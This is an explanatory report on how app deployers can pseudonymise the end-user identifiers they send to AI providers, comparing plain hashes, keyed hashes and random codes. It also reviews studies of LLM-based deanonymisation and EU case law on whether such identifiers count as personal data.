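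A provider might have a better reason than advertising to compare the hashes. Someone it had banned from its own chatbot could return through a deployer's product, and a matching hash would reveal this. That would help against misuse, but the provider would then know who the person was, which the identifier was supposed to prevent.

The cases above come from advertising and data broking, and none shows an AI provider comparing deployers' identifiers with its own accounts. A deployer cannot see whether a provider does this, so a deployer that sends plain hashes of email addresses is relying on the provider not to do it.

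### Keeping addresses out of the logs

Hashing still offers modest protection against casual exposure. A provider's engineers, support staff and contractors may all see request logs, and with hashed identifiers they don't see users' email addresses listed there. A screenshot of the logs in a bug report doesn't identify anyone at a glance either. Despite their criticism, FTC staff accept that hash functions have valid security uses.

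The privacy scholar Peter Swire raised a similar case with Felten in a 2012 comment. He wrote that in many companies, many employees see hashed Social Security numbers, and the hashing helps stop them from identifying people. Felten replied that employees who shouldn't see the number don't need to see its hash either, because the hash only takes up space on the screen.

Felten's answer works less well for AI providers, which can't simply hide the column because engineers investigating misuse need a code to tell users apart. But Swire was describing hashes made with a secret that the employees did not know. A plain hash involves no secret, so an employee curious about a neighbour can hash the neighbour's email address and search the logs for the result.

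Recovering an address from its hash does not take special equipment. Culnane and colleagues pointed out that hashing software comes with many ordinary packages, including R, which statisticians use every day. They were answering Britain's statistics office, which had argued that people in its secure research environment lacked the tools to undo its coded names. In their Australian report, Culnane and colleagues compared such protections to writing "confidential" on an envelope, which deters well-behaved people but not someone determined to snoop.

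Hashing the address has some value because most people who handle a provider's logs presumably won't try to reverse it. It loses that value if the logs are stolen, because a thief can run a dictionary attack at leisure. A random code would keep the student's address out of the logs just as well, and a thief couldn't work out the address from the code by guessing.

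## Do keyed hashes and random identifiers protect better?

Keyed hashes and random codes both protect an email address much better than a plain hash does, because they depend on information that only the deployer has. In a short summary of its advice, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) gives a secret key and a lookup table as examples of such information.

### How a keyed hash works

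According to ENISA's *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a handbook from the EU's cybersecurity agency, HMAC is by far the most popular keyed hash in internet protocols. If the homework app used it, the steps would be:

1. Before launch, the developer generates a long random key and stores it on the app's server.
2. When a student logs in, the server strips any spaces from the email address and switches it to lower case.
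3. The server puts the key and the address through HMAC, which hashes them together twice.
4. The server sends the resulting code to the provider as the end-user identifier. The key stays on the server.

The formula for the third step is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

K is the key, m is the address, H is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings. The patterns ipad and opad are fixed and public. The ⊕ operation combines the key with each pattern, giving one version of the key for the inner hash and another for the outer.

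The same key and address always give the same code, so the provider can still recognise a returning student. But even if the provider has a list of 5 billion addresses that includes the student's, it can't turn any of them into a code, because it doesn't have the key.

It could try to guess the key instead, so the key has to be hard to guess. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) contrast a date, which is a poor key, with 20 random letters and digits. A decade contains only about 3,650 dates, while there are about 7 × 10³⁵ strings of 20 letters and digits, counting capitals separately. Trying all of those strings would take more than 20 quintillion years at 844 million SHA-256 hashes a second, the rate Marx and colleagues reached in 2018.

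An attacker may not need the key if they can get the app to use it for them. ENISA calls this access to a "black box". For example, if support staff have a page that shows a student's code when they enter the student's email address, anyone who can open the page can test addresses. The EDPB therefore advises organisations to control access to the system that makes the codes, limit how fast it runs and log its use.

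The app's server also has to compute the keyed hash, because computing it in the student's browser would give every student the key. OpenRouter accepts what it calls a "client-side hash", and a developer could take "client" to mean the browser, though it presumably means the deployer's software.

### What salts and slow hashes add

Salts come from password storage. Ali and Dyo explain that a website stores a different salt beside each password hash, so a thief has to compute a separate dictionary for each password. Some Wi-Fi tracking firms instead used one "salt" for a whole day's records and relied on keeping it secret, so it was effectively a key.

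If the homework and counselling apps used different salts, their codes would no longer match directly, even if the provider knew both salts. But the provider could still test addresses against each app's codes. In a comment under the post by Acar and colleagues, a reader objected that salting solves the problem of reversible hashes. Acar replied that companies can't use salted hashes to match customers with each other. Another reader pointed out that a company could upload the salt too, although Facebook might not want to rehash all its users for one advertiser.

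Slow hashes also come from password storage. Argon2, which won an international password-hashing competition in 2015, is designed to use a lot of memory and computing time for each guess. The table shows roughly how much computing time a provider would need to identify the app's 50,000 students under each method. The figures are based on 844 million SHA-256 hashes a second and, for Argon2, a tenth of a second per guess on one processor core.

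| Identifier | Testing one known address | Testing 5 billion addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SHA-256 | Instant | 6 seconds |
| SHA-256 with one known salt for the whole app | Instant | 6 seconds |
| SHA-256 with a different known salt for each student | Instant | 3.4 days |
| Argon2 with one known salt for the whole app | 0.1 seconds | 16 years on one core, 6 days on 1,000 |
| HMAC with a strong secret key | Not feasible | Not feasible |

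A slow hash greatly increases the computation needed to identify every user, but it does almost nothing to protect a student whose address the provider already has. This is a serious gap when the provider runs its own chatbot, because it may already have the addresses of that chatbot's customers.

Slow hashes are more useful when combined with a key. Ali and Dyo propose running Argon2 or a similar function with a secret value, so that an attacker who obtains the secret still has to run a slow computation for every guess. The EDPB similarly recommends hash functions designed for passwords as building blocks, and names Argon2 as a typical example. The homework app would need little extra computation, since it could compute each student's code once and store it.

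### A random code in a table

When a student signs up, the server can instead generate a random code and save it in the student's account record. Because the code is random, the provider can't reproduce it by repeating a calculation.

ENISA considers this strong protection but warns that it scales badly, because the organisation has to store the whole table and check it whenever a new entry arrives. This matters less for a deployer that already keeps an account for every user. The table would be one extra column for the homework app, and 50,000 codes would take up 1.8 megabytes at 36 characters each, the usual length of a UUID.

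The codes need to be long. If the app gave its students random six-digit numbers without checking for repeats, about 1,250 pairs of students would share a number, and blocking one student would also block the other. With UUIDs, the chance of even one repeat is negligible. Numbering the students in order also avoids repeats, but ENISA points out that the numbers reveal the order of the entries, so the provider could tell that user 49,990 had joined recently.

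Random codes also have a long-term advantage because they have no algorithm to break. A keyed hash depends on the strength of its algorithm, and the EDPB notes that advances in codebreaking could weaken it.

### Theft, loss and deletion

Culnane and colleagues warned the Australian statistics bureau that anyone who steals the key can reverse keyed codes as easily as plain hashes. The thief would still need the codes and a list of addresses to test, so a student whose address was on no list would stay hidden. Someone who steals a lookup table can identify every student without guessing.

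However, a key is easier to guard than a lookup table, because it is short and the app can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that calculates with a key without revealing it. ENISA says that an organisation should never keep the secret in the same file as the data it protects. If an app follows this advice, a thief who steals its whole customer database still can't tell which student has which code, provided the database doesn't also contain the codes. A lookup table is usually stored in that database, next to the email addresses, so the thief would get it too.

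If the key or table were stolen, the app would have to issue new codes. The provider would then see 50,000 apparently new users, and its blocks on the old codes would stop working. The old codes would remain in the provider's logs, where anyone with the stolen key or table could still link them to users.

Accidentally losing the key or the table would have the same effect on blocks. A key is easier to back up because it stays the same, whereas a backup of the table lacks anyone who signed up after it was made.

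The app also has to find the user behind a code when the provider reports a problem. With a table, it can look the user up directly. With HMAC, even the app can't reverse the calculation, so it has to recompute the codes of its known users until one matches. ENISA concludes that keyed hashes are probably not the most practical choice for an organisation that often needs to do this, and suggests encryption, which the key holder can reverse. This objection applies mainly to much larger services or slow hashes, because checking 50,000 students' codes would take a fraction of a second.

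The EDPB illustrates the procedure with a medical advice app. The quality-control team sees symptoms and advice under pseudonyms. If a patient received dangerous advice, the team sends the pseudonym and a message to the operations team, which looks up the patient and delivers the message. The homework app could pass on a provider's warning in the same way, without the provider learning the student's name.

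The two methods differ more when a student asks the app to delete their account. If the app used a random code, it can delete the table entry linking that code to the student. The provider may still hold conversations under the code, but the app can no longer identify who wrote them. If the app used a keyed hash, anyone with the key and the student's address can still recreate the code. The app can't destroy the key without changing everyone else's code.

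That permanence helps with enforcement. A blocked student who deletes the account and signs up again with the same address gets the same keyed code, so the block still applies. With random codes, the student would get a new one and avoid the block, unless the app kept a separate list of blocked people. A drawback of hashing the address is that an innocent student who changes email provider gets a new code.

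A student who also wants the provider's copy deleted needs to know their code. The EDPB says that people should be able to exercise their data protection rights if they can supply their pseudonym and prove it is theirs, and that organisations should explain how to obtain it. The app should therefore pass the deletion request to the provider before deleting its own table entry, or nobody will know which records to delete.

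For most apps, a random code is probably simpler and safer. A keyed hash makes more sense when the developer wants to recognise returning users without keeping a list of them.

### Two apps, two codes

With plain hashes, the homework app and the counselling app sent the provider the same code for the same student. If each app adds its own secret key to the hash, the provider receives two codes with no visible connection, as it would with random codes.

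The same separation can hide an abuser. Someone could ask for one part of a dangerous procedure in the homework app and another part in the counselling app, and the provider would see two users with one odd question each. Someone who used five products would look like five light users, and blocking one code would leave the other four working.

The provider could never rely on matching users across apps, so losing that ability matters less. Two codes match only if a user gave both deployers the same email address, and both deployers cleaned it up the same way and hashed it with the same function. OpenAI also accepts hashed account numbers, which differ from one app to the next. The people most determined to misuse a model are presumably the least likely to use one address everywhere.

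Deployers could restore the match by sharing one key, but the EDPB generally recommends against this. More copies of a key mean more chances for it to leak, and each company could identify people in the others' records.

Large sign-in systems adopted the same approach years ago. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets the company that runs the sign-in give each website a different identifier for the same person, called a pairwise identifier. One method the standard suggests is to hash the website's domain together with the person's account number and a "salt". The company keeps the salt secret, so it is again effectively a key.

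Sign in with Apple gives each developer its own identifier for a user and keeps it the same across that developer's apps. Users can also hide their email address, and Apple then creates a forwarding address for each developer. If the student hid their email address in both apps, even plain hashes would no longer match.

But these systems hide the connection between a person's accounts only from the websites, and the company that handles the sign-in can still see it. Apple knows which services a person signs in to and can disable the person's account. With a separate key for each product, the AI provider can't see the connection, and no other company is given that ability. This protects privacy better than Apple's arrangement but makes it harder to catch someone who moves between products.

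### Changing the code every week or month

A deployer can also limit how long the provider can follow a student within one app. The EDPB gives the example of choosing a new random key each day, so that records can be linked within a day but not across days. The homework app could change its key weekly or monthly. If it also destroyed the old keys, a later break-in at the app wouldn't expose the earlier codes. Ali and Dyo note that a leaked secret exposes only the records from the period when it was in use.

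If a student asks one question a day and pastes in their name once during the year, a permanent code links the name to 365 questions, a monthly code to about 30, and a weekly code to seven.

Changing the codes weakens enforcement. If the provider blocks a student on the 20th and the codes change on the 1st, the block lasts less than two weeks. Patterns also become harder to detect. If a provider investigated after ten suspicious requests and someone made one every three days, a permanent code would reach the threshold in about a month, but a weekly code would never get past three. Weekly codes would break up the slow, persistent probing that OpenAI expected from people seeking biological weapons.

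The deployer can fix the first problem. When the provider reports a blocked code, the app can look up the student and refuse them service, or stop changing that student's code. This works only if the app notices the block in time and is willing to act, and it doesn't help with patterns the provider never detects. Rotation may also bring back the danger to innocent users, since a provider that sees repeated violations from apparently new users may decide the problem is the app.

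Rotating identifiers doesn't fit easily with the instructions from OpenAI and OpenRouter, which ask for a stable identifier but don't say how long it should last. For people who aren't logged in, OpenAI accepts a code that lasts only a single visit, much less than a month. Since OpenAI usually keeps logs for no more than 30 days, changing the code monthly might limit its tracking only slightly in ordinary cases. It would limit tracking more for blocks and flagged content.

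### What official guidance recommends

European guidance is fairly consistent that plain hashes protect poorly. ENISA rates them as weak, keyed hashes as robust while the key is safe, and random codes as strong while the table linking them to users is safe. It also suggests using different keys for different sectors. The EDPB is stricter and requires the method to involve a secret. It gives a plain SHA-256 hash of a name as an example of a method that fails.

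The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions (EDPS) published a joint paper on hashing, *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). According to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the regulators suggest measures including encrypting the data before hashing, encrypting the hash, and adding a salt or random noise. They also expect companies to analyse the risk of re-identification across the whole process, including the other information they keep.

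The Spanish edition, AEPD and EDPS's *Introducción al hash*, treats reused and single-use salts separately. A single-use salt would give the student a new code with every request, so it would not help detect repeated misuse.

The EDPB wants organisations to use the same pseudonym for a person across as little data as possible, and to prefer a new one for each transaction where the purpose allows it. The closest fit for abuse detection is what the EDPB calls a relationship pseudonym, which stays the same only within one relationship, such as a student's use of the homework app. The EDPB accepts this if linking the records may become necessary and would be lawful.

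These points come from a draft that the EDPB put out for consultation in January 2025. Privacy Laws & Business expected a final version later that year and complained in *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) that the draft left open how companies should judge in practice whether their pseudonyms work. The EDPB later drafted separate *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

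Providers' instructions allow everything this guidance recommends but don't require it. Anthropic suggests a UUID, which fits the guidance well if it is random. OpenRouter's advice to use internal IDs and leave out personal information is also sensible. OpenAI's advice is the weakest, because the most obvious way to follow it is to use a plain hash, which ENISA and the EDPB warn against.

One extra sentence telling developers to use a random code or a secret key would fix this. Deployers can already do so, since either kind of code fits in the existing field.

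### What the app and the provider still know

No key stops the app from identifying the student, because anyone who can make the codes can also trace them back to students. Culnane and colleagues suggest splitting a key among several trusted people so that nobody can use it alone. That could work for a statistics office that links its records occasionally. But the homework app needs a code whenever a student asks a question, so its server must be able to make one without anyone's approval. A court order, a curious employee or a request from the provider could still lead to the student's name.

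The provider still sees every request that carries the same code, and can learn from the pattern without knowing the address. ENISA describes an imaginary social network that gives a contractor its access logs with well-disguised network addresses. The contractor can't undo the disguise, but it can still identify the heaviest users by counting how often each code appears. An AI provider could do the same with the homework app's students, and would also see when each student was awake and what they asked.

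## Can people be recognised from what they write, whatever their identifier?

Some people can be recognised from what they write, and a better identifier doesn't prevent this. A random code reveals nothing about the student, but the provider can use it to group all of their requests into one readable file. If that file contains enough identifying detail, the provider can work out who the student is without the app's key or lookup table.

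### AOL's numbered searchers

In August 2006 the American internet company AOL published, for research, about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 users. It had replaced each user name with a number, which linked one person's searches over three months, much as an end-user identifier would.

User 4417749 searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, home sales in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The New York Times traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006) quotes from the newspaper's account and also mentions that Arnold often researched her friends' medical ailments.

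User 4417749 could be identified without reversing the number, because very few people could have made all of those searches, even if many could have made any one of them. AOL withdrew the file within days, but copies had already spread. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that AOL's chief technology officer left, that the company fired two other workers, and that some of the searches contained Social Security numbers.

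Netflix released its customers' film ratings without their names. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could link a customer to a public profile on the film site IMDb. Their method gave more weight to obscure films, because fewer people had rated them.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran both cases with AI models. For Netflix, they took 1,000 customers at a time and supplied a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the stars and dates slightly wrong. With ratings of eight films, the 2008 method picked the right customer about 98% of the time. With only two, its accuracy was 56% to 60%, compared with 79% for GPT-5, which was given only plain-language instructions, and 53% for Claude 4.5.

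Researchers gave an AI agent with web access 40 AOL search histories, leaving out people who had searched for their own names. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. But the researchers had chosen histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, so 10 in 40 is weak evidence of how often the agent could identify AOL users in general.

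### What people tell a chatbot

Chatbot requests are usually longer than web searches and often contain personal material. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests to OpenAI's models. People pasting in letters and forms could explain the translation figure. The researchers also warned that software that detects identifiers misses other sensitive topics, such as sexual preferences and drug use.

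*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) has the largest recent count of chat messages containing personal information. Paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which totalled 1.24 million messages. An AI classifier found personal information in 34.5% of the messages and sorted those into 20 categories. The table shows some of the categories, converted to shares of all messages.

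| Kind of information | Share of messages with personal information | Roughly how many of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 1 in 12 |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 1 in 26 |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1 in 75 |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 1 in 145 |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 1 in 200 |

The donors had sent roughly a thousand messages each. At a rate of one message in 145, an average history would contain about seven with a personal identifier, along with 13 about physical health and more than 80 about work or education. Some people presumably sent far more of these than average. Half of the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

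These were people using ChatGPT for whatever they liked. A homework app's requests would probably be narrower, and a counselling app's much more personal.

### From a forum account to a name

Even a file without a name in it may describe someone whom an AI model can find. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often this works, using two figures that are easy to confuse:

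- *Recall* is the share of findable people whom the method identifies correctly.
- *Precision* is the share of the method's answers that are correct.

A method that correctly identifies one person in a thousand and makes no match for the rest has perfect precision but almost no recall. Matching everyone may improve recall, but it will attach many files to the wrong people.

The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts and used an AI model to remove names, web addresses and account handles, but kept details such as employers, places and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90%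 of the names it gave were correct (its precision).

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which someone curious about a single student could easily afford. Trying to identify all 50,000 of the homework app's students would cost $50,000 to $200,000, far more than the $2,000 a data firm would have charged in 2018 to reverse their hashed email addresses.

A second experiment ran in the opposite direction. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users, this time demanding 99% precision. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1% of them, or about one person. Comparing AI-written summaries of the accounts by similarity found 4.4%. When an AI model also examined the most similar accounts and judged which one matched, recall rose to 45.1%, or about 445 people. (The paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the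 full pool at the same precision, so the exact figure is a little uncertain.)

The comparison with 0.1% somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for neat tables of ratings, and here it had to work from a list of 332 attributes such as skills, cities and employers. But this is also why the result matters for chat logs, which aren't neat tables either. Searching them for identities used to be impractical because a human investigator would have needed hours to do it.

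### Larger crowds and longer files

Being one of a large crowd offers some protection against being recognised. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues' method identified 68% of people among 1,000 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and 55% among 89,000. If the trend continued, it would still identify about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, though the researchers didn't test pools that large.

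People who had written more were easier to recognise. Researchers took 9,781 people who discussed films in several Reddit communities and treated each person's posts in the largest community as one account and their posts elsewhere as another. They tried to match the two accounts using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

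In a third test, the researchers split each person's Reddit comments into two halves of at least 100 comments, separated by a year. They still matched the halves for about a third of people at 99% precision. People's city, profession and hobbies often stay the same over a year, even as other circumstances change.

How easily people can be identified also depends on what they write about. When the agent tried to identify 36 people from a Reddit forum about software careers, it found only nine. Many of the 36 had discussed the same generic topics as everyone else. A student who only asks about quadratic equations should be at least as hard to identify.

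### Scientists interviewed by an AI

People may be less guarded when they talk to a machine than when they post on a public forum. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, after redacting some details, in which an AI had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI.

The day after the release, Li reported to Anthropic that the redactions could fail (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Li found 24 scientists who mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them. In several cases, people had revealed the identifying details gradually, as the AI asked follow-up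 questions.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a reasonable answer for volunteers who knew their words would be published, if they understood the risk, but it wouldn't help a student who had never heard of the provider.

Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they accepted nine after checking by hand, a precision of 82%. There was no answer key, so a human reader had to judge how well each transcript fitted the scientist's public record. Ko and colleagues, working separately, confirmed six.

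All three studies concentrated on scientists, who publish descriptions of their work under their own names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and got consistent matches for 43 (3.4%). Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's dataset rather than a person, and others changed when they repeated the search. Some of the 43 may also be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake four times.

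Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so that they would have correct answers to check against. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models could do so in 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

Counting only confident answers, the models identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together usually point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast. For the six strongest setups, 89% to 97% of the names the models labelled high-confidence were right, compared with 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed.

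### Matching a chat to a known customer

An AI provider may not need the web to identify a writer, because it may already have earlier conversations under that person's name to compare with. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested a scenario in which a person first uses a provider under their own name and later switches to a go-between that passes on only the text. A deployer that uses random identifiers is a similar go-between.

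The researchers used real conversations from SWE-Chat, which contains programmers' exchanges with coding agents, and WildChat, which contains general conversations with OpenAI's models. Software compared each anonymous conversation with earlier ones by known users, then either named the closest match or rejected that match.

The researchers set the software so that it wrongly matched no more than 10% of people with no earlier history. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the SWE-Chat users with a history, and for up to about 10% of such WildChat users. Random guessing would have reached at most 5% and 1% respectively. The SWE-Chat result comes from only about 30 people. They each had many more conversations than the WildChat users, which probably explains much of the difference.

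A 10% error rate can produce more wrong matches than correct ones when most people have no named account to find. Suppose 10,000 of the homework app's 50,000 students also have named accounts with the provider. At the WildChat rates, the software would correctly link up to 1,000 of them, but it could also link as many as 4,000 of the other 40,000 students to strangers' accounts. A provider that acted on every match would then be acting against the wrong student most of the time. A stricter setting would produce fewer wrong matches but also fewer correct ones.

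The end-user identifier could make matching easier. Pham and colleagues' software assessed each conversation separately and counted a person as found if it linked any one of their conversations to them. If all of the student's conversations carry the same identifier, one correct link reveals who wrote them all. A provider could also compare all the conversations at once, which would probably work better than comparing single conversations with a median length of about 50 words.

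Ko and colleagues examined whether people can be recognised when their conversations are not grouped by user. They had 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from a group of at most 12 people, with no record of who wrote which. They masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 revealing conversations and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a place, an institution, a research topic and the timing of events mentioned in different conversations. Most of the other conversations narrowed the choice only to a broad category of people.

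### What this means for a provider's logs

None of these studies used API logs grouped by end-user identifier, so their percentages don't apply to the homework app. Lermen and colleagues say the Hacker News profiles they studied were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page haven't tried to hide. Wen and Li studied people who had chosen to answer questions about themselves in public, and warn against treating their results as a rate for the general population.

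Both also needed a public record to match against. Many 15-year-olds have no LinkedIn page, publications or company biography, so a web search may find nothing even if the file describes them in detail. A teacher or neighbour who read the file might recognise them at once, but none of these experiments tested whether people who know the writer could identify them.

The provider has some advantages that the researchers lacked. It knows which app sent the request, so if the app serves a single school, the number of possible authors falls from millions to a few hundred. It sees the time of each request as well as the text. And the counselling app's clients may describe their jobs, families and towns at length, because the service works better when they do.

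The studies establish that removing the email address from a log doesn't make the log anonymous. In a large enough collection of conversations, some people will be identifiable, and the provider can't easily tell in advance which ones. The number depends mostly on the product and on how long the files grow. Measuring it would require tests on real logs, which a provider could run with users who agreed to take part.

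### Shorter files, masked names and deleted logs

A code that lasts for one visit keeps each file short, which makes it harder to work out who wrote it. This helps most when the clues are spread over many visits, and less if the student says everything in one sitting. Each of Anthropic's interviews was a single conversation.

A provider can also use the text of conversations to link one person's records across different identifiers. Pham and colleagues sorted anonymous conversations into groups by probable author and scored the groups on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every group contains all of one person's conversations and nobody else's. They scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random grouping. So a provider could partly get around changing identifiers, but would make many mistakes.

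Deployers can mask personal details before they send a request. This handles the easiest case, a name at the top of an essay, but is much less effective against other clues. Wen and Li tested several masking methods on 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Standard software for masking names, places and organisations reduced the models' average success from 75% to 62%, and at least one of 12 setups still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job next to the length of time someone had held it.

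A model that Wen and Li trained to find those phrases did better. Removing the phrases it marked, which made up less than 3% of the text, reduced average success to 35%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well, but it isn't much use to a student who needs an answer about their actual essay. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting prompts in a neutral style or replacing identifiers with placeholders made almost no difference to whether their software could link a user.

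Even when masking prevents a user from being identified, the remaining text may let a provider infer their traits, rightly or wrongly. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves and asked an AI model to guess each user's country, gender and age group from the rest. The model guessed country well and gender fairly well, often from the first 5% of a person's messages. But it misclassified half of the women as men, largely because they asked about technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

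Deleting logs quickly limits how much there is to read, but it doesn't prevent identification while the logs exist, since Li needed only four minutes per transcript. Zaman and Garimella found that people revealed personal information at a fairly steady rate, with 52% of it in the first half of their histories. If someone sent a thousand messages evenly over a year, a 30-day log would hold about 80 of them. At the average rate, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of those 80 contained a personal identifier. The full year would include about seven such messages.

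Deletion also protects against methods and evidence that don't exist yet. Li set aside one promising match because the scientist's paper had apparently not come out, and noted that publication could make the person identifiable. Models are also getting better at identifying people. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of people before any masking, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Conversations that a provider keeps for longer because its software flagged them, including those of students flagged by mistake, will be exposed to future methods and evidence.

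## Does the law treat these identifiers as personal data?

Under European law, an end-user identifier is personal data when the deployer holds it. It will often also be personal data when the provider holds it, mainly because of the text that comes with it. US law is less uniform. The FTC has acted against companies that described persistent identifiers as harmless, and California has its own definitions.

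The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. If the student's questions are personal data when the provider holds them, somebody needs a legal basis for keeping them there, and the student can request a copy or their deletion. The student has neither right if the questions are anonymous.

### What makes someone identifiable

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, for example through an identification number or an online identifier.

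Under the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation, which Acar and colleagues quote in full, nobody should be able to attribute the data to a specific person without "additional information". The organisation must keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures. For the homework app, the additional information would be the secret key or the table of random codes.

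Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. A file of pseudonymous posts may therefore become personal data as AI agents make it cheaper to find the author, even if its contents stay the same.

### Banco Popular's shareholders

When one organisation has the codes and another has the names, it is less obvious whose means of identifying people count. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The case arose under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets "personal data" the same way under those rules and the GDPR.

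In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, forced the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular at the expense of its shareholders and some of its creditors. It later invited them to comment on whether they should receive compensation. They first proved who they were, then commented through an online form, and software gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with the codes but no names, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names.

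Several people complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that it had sent Deloitte no personal data, because Deloitte couldn't tell who had written what. The EU's General Court sided with the SRB in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that ruling aside on 4 September 2025, so summaries based on the 2023 ruling are out of date.

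The Court of Justice did reject the EDPS's broadest argument, that coded data are personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could identify who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte could do either.

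Drawing on earlier cases, the Court said that identification isn't reasonably likely if the law forbids it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. But a person can be identifiable to an organisation that has a legal way to get the missing information from someone else, as in *Breyer* (2016), which concerned website visitors' IP addresses. So a provider whose contract let it demand a user's name from the deployer would struggle to argue that the user's code is anonymous.

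Text alone can also be enough to identify someone. In 2024 the Court considered a press release that described a person without naming them, and asked whether readers could use the internet to work out who it was. The same question applies to the student's file of homework questions.

The information must also relate to the person, and the Court held that a personal opinion always relates to whoever holds it. An essay about the student's own beliefs therefore clearly relates to the student. An algebra question expresses no opinion, but information can also relate to someone through its purpose or effect. If a provider scans questions to decide whether to block the user who wrote them, even the algebra question arguably relates to that user through its purpose.

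Deloitte had a stronger case than an AI provider would for saying that it couldn't identify anyone. Each code referred to a single comment, so Deloitte couldn't use the codes to collect everything one shareholder had written. Most of the 23,822 comments the SRB received were duplicates, and Deloitte saw only one version of each. An end-user identifier is meant to link one person's requests, and some providers have millions of named chatbot customers to compare those requests with.

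The EDPS also argued that, because Deloitte worked for the SRB under a contract, there was no need to fully assess whether Deloitte itself had the means to identify people. The Court decided the case on other grounds and didn't consider this argument. The open question matters to many AI providers, because one that handles requests only on a deployer's instructions might have to treat them as the deployer's personal data, even if it couldn't identify the users by itself.

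### The Board adjusts its position

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had supported the EDPS in court. In its summary of the January 2025 draft guidelines, the EDPB said pseudonymised data remain personal even when another party keeps the information needed to identify people. After the judgment, that statement can't be right in every case.

The Board heard from 115 participants in December 2025 while working on both sets of guidelines, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Its newer draft, on anonymisation, is closer to the Court's view. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* describes the draft's approach as specific to each recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

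The older draft is still useful for text. As Privacy Laws & Business explain, organisations should consider whether someone could identify people using outside information, such as social media posts. If so, they may need to alter the data further or restrict who can use it. For the homework app, this applies to the text of students' questions as well as the code. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they often influence courts, according to Mondaq's *EDPB release pseudonymization guidelines to enhance GDPR compliance*.

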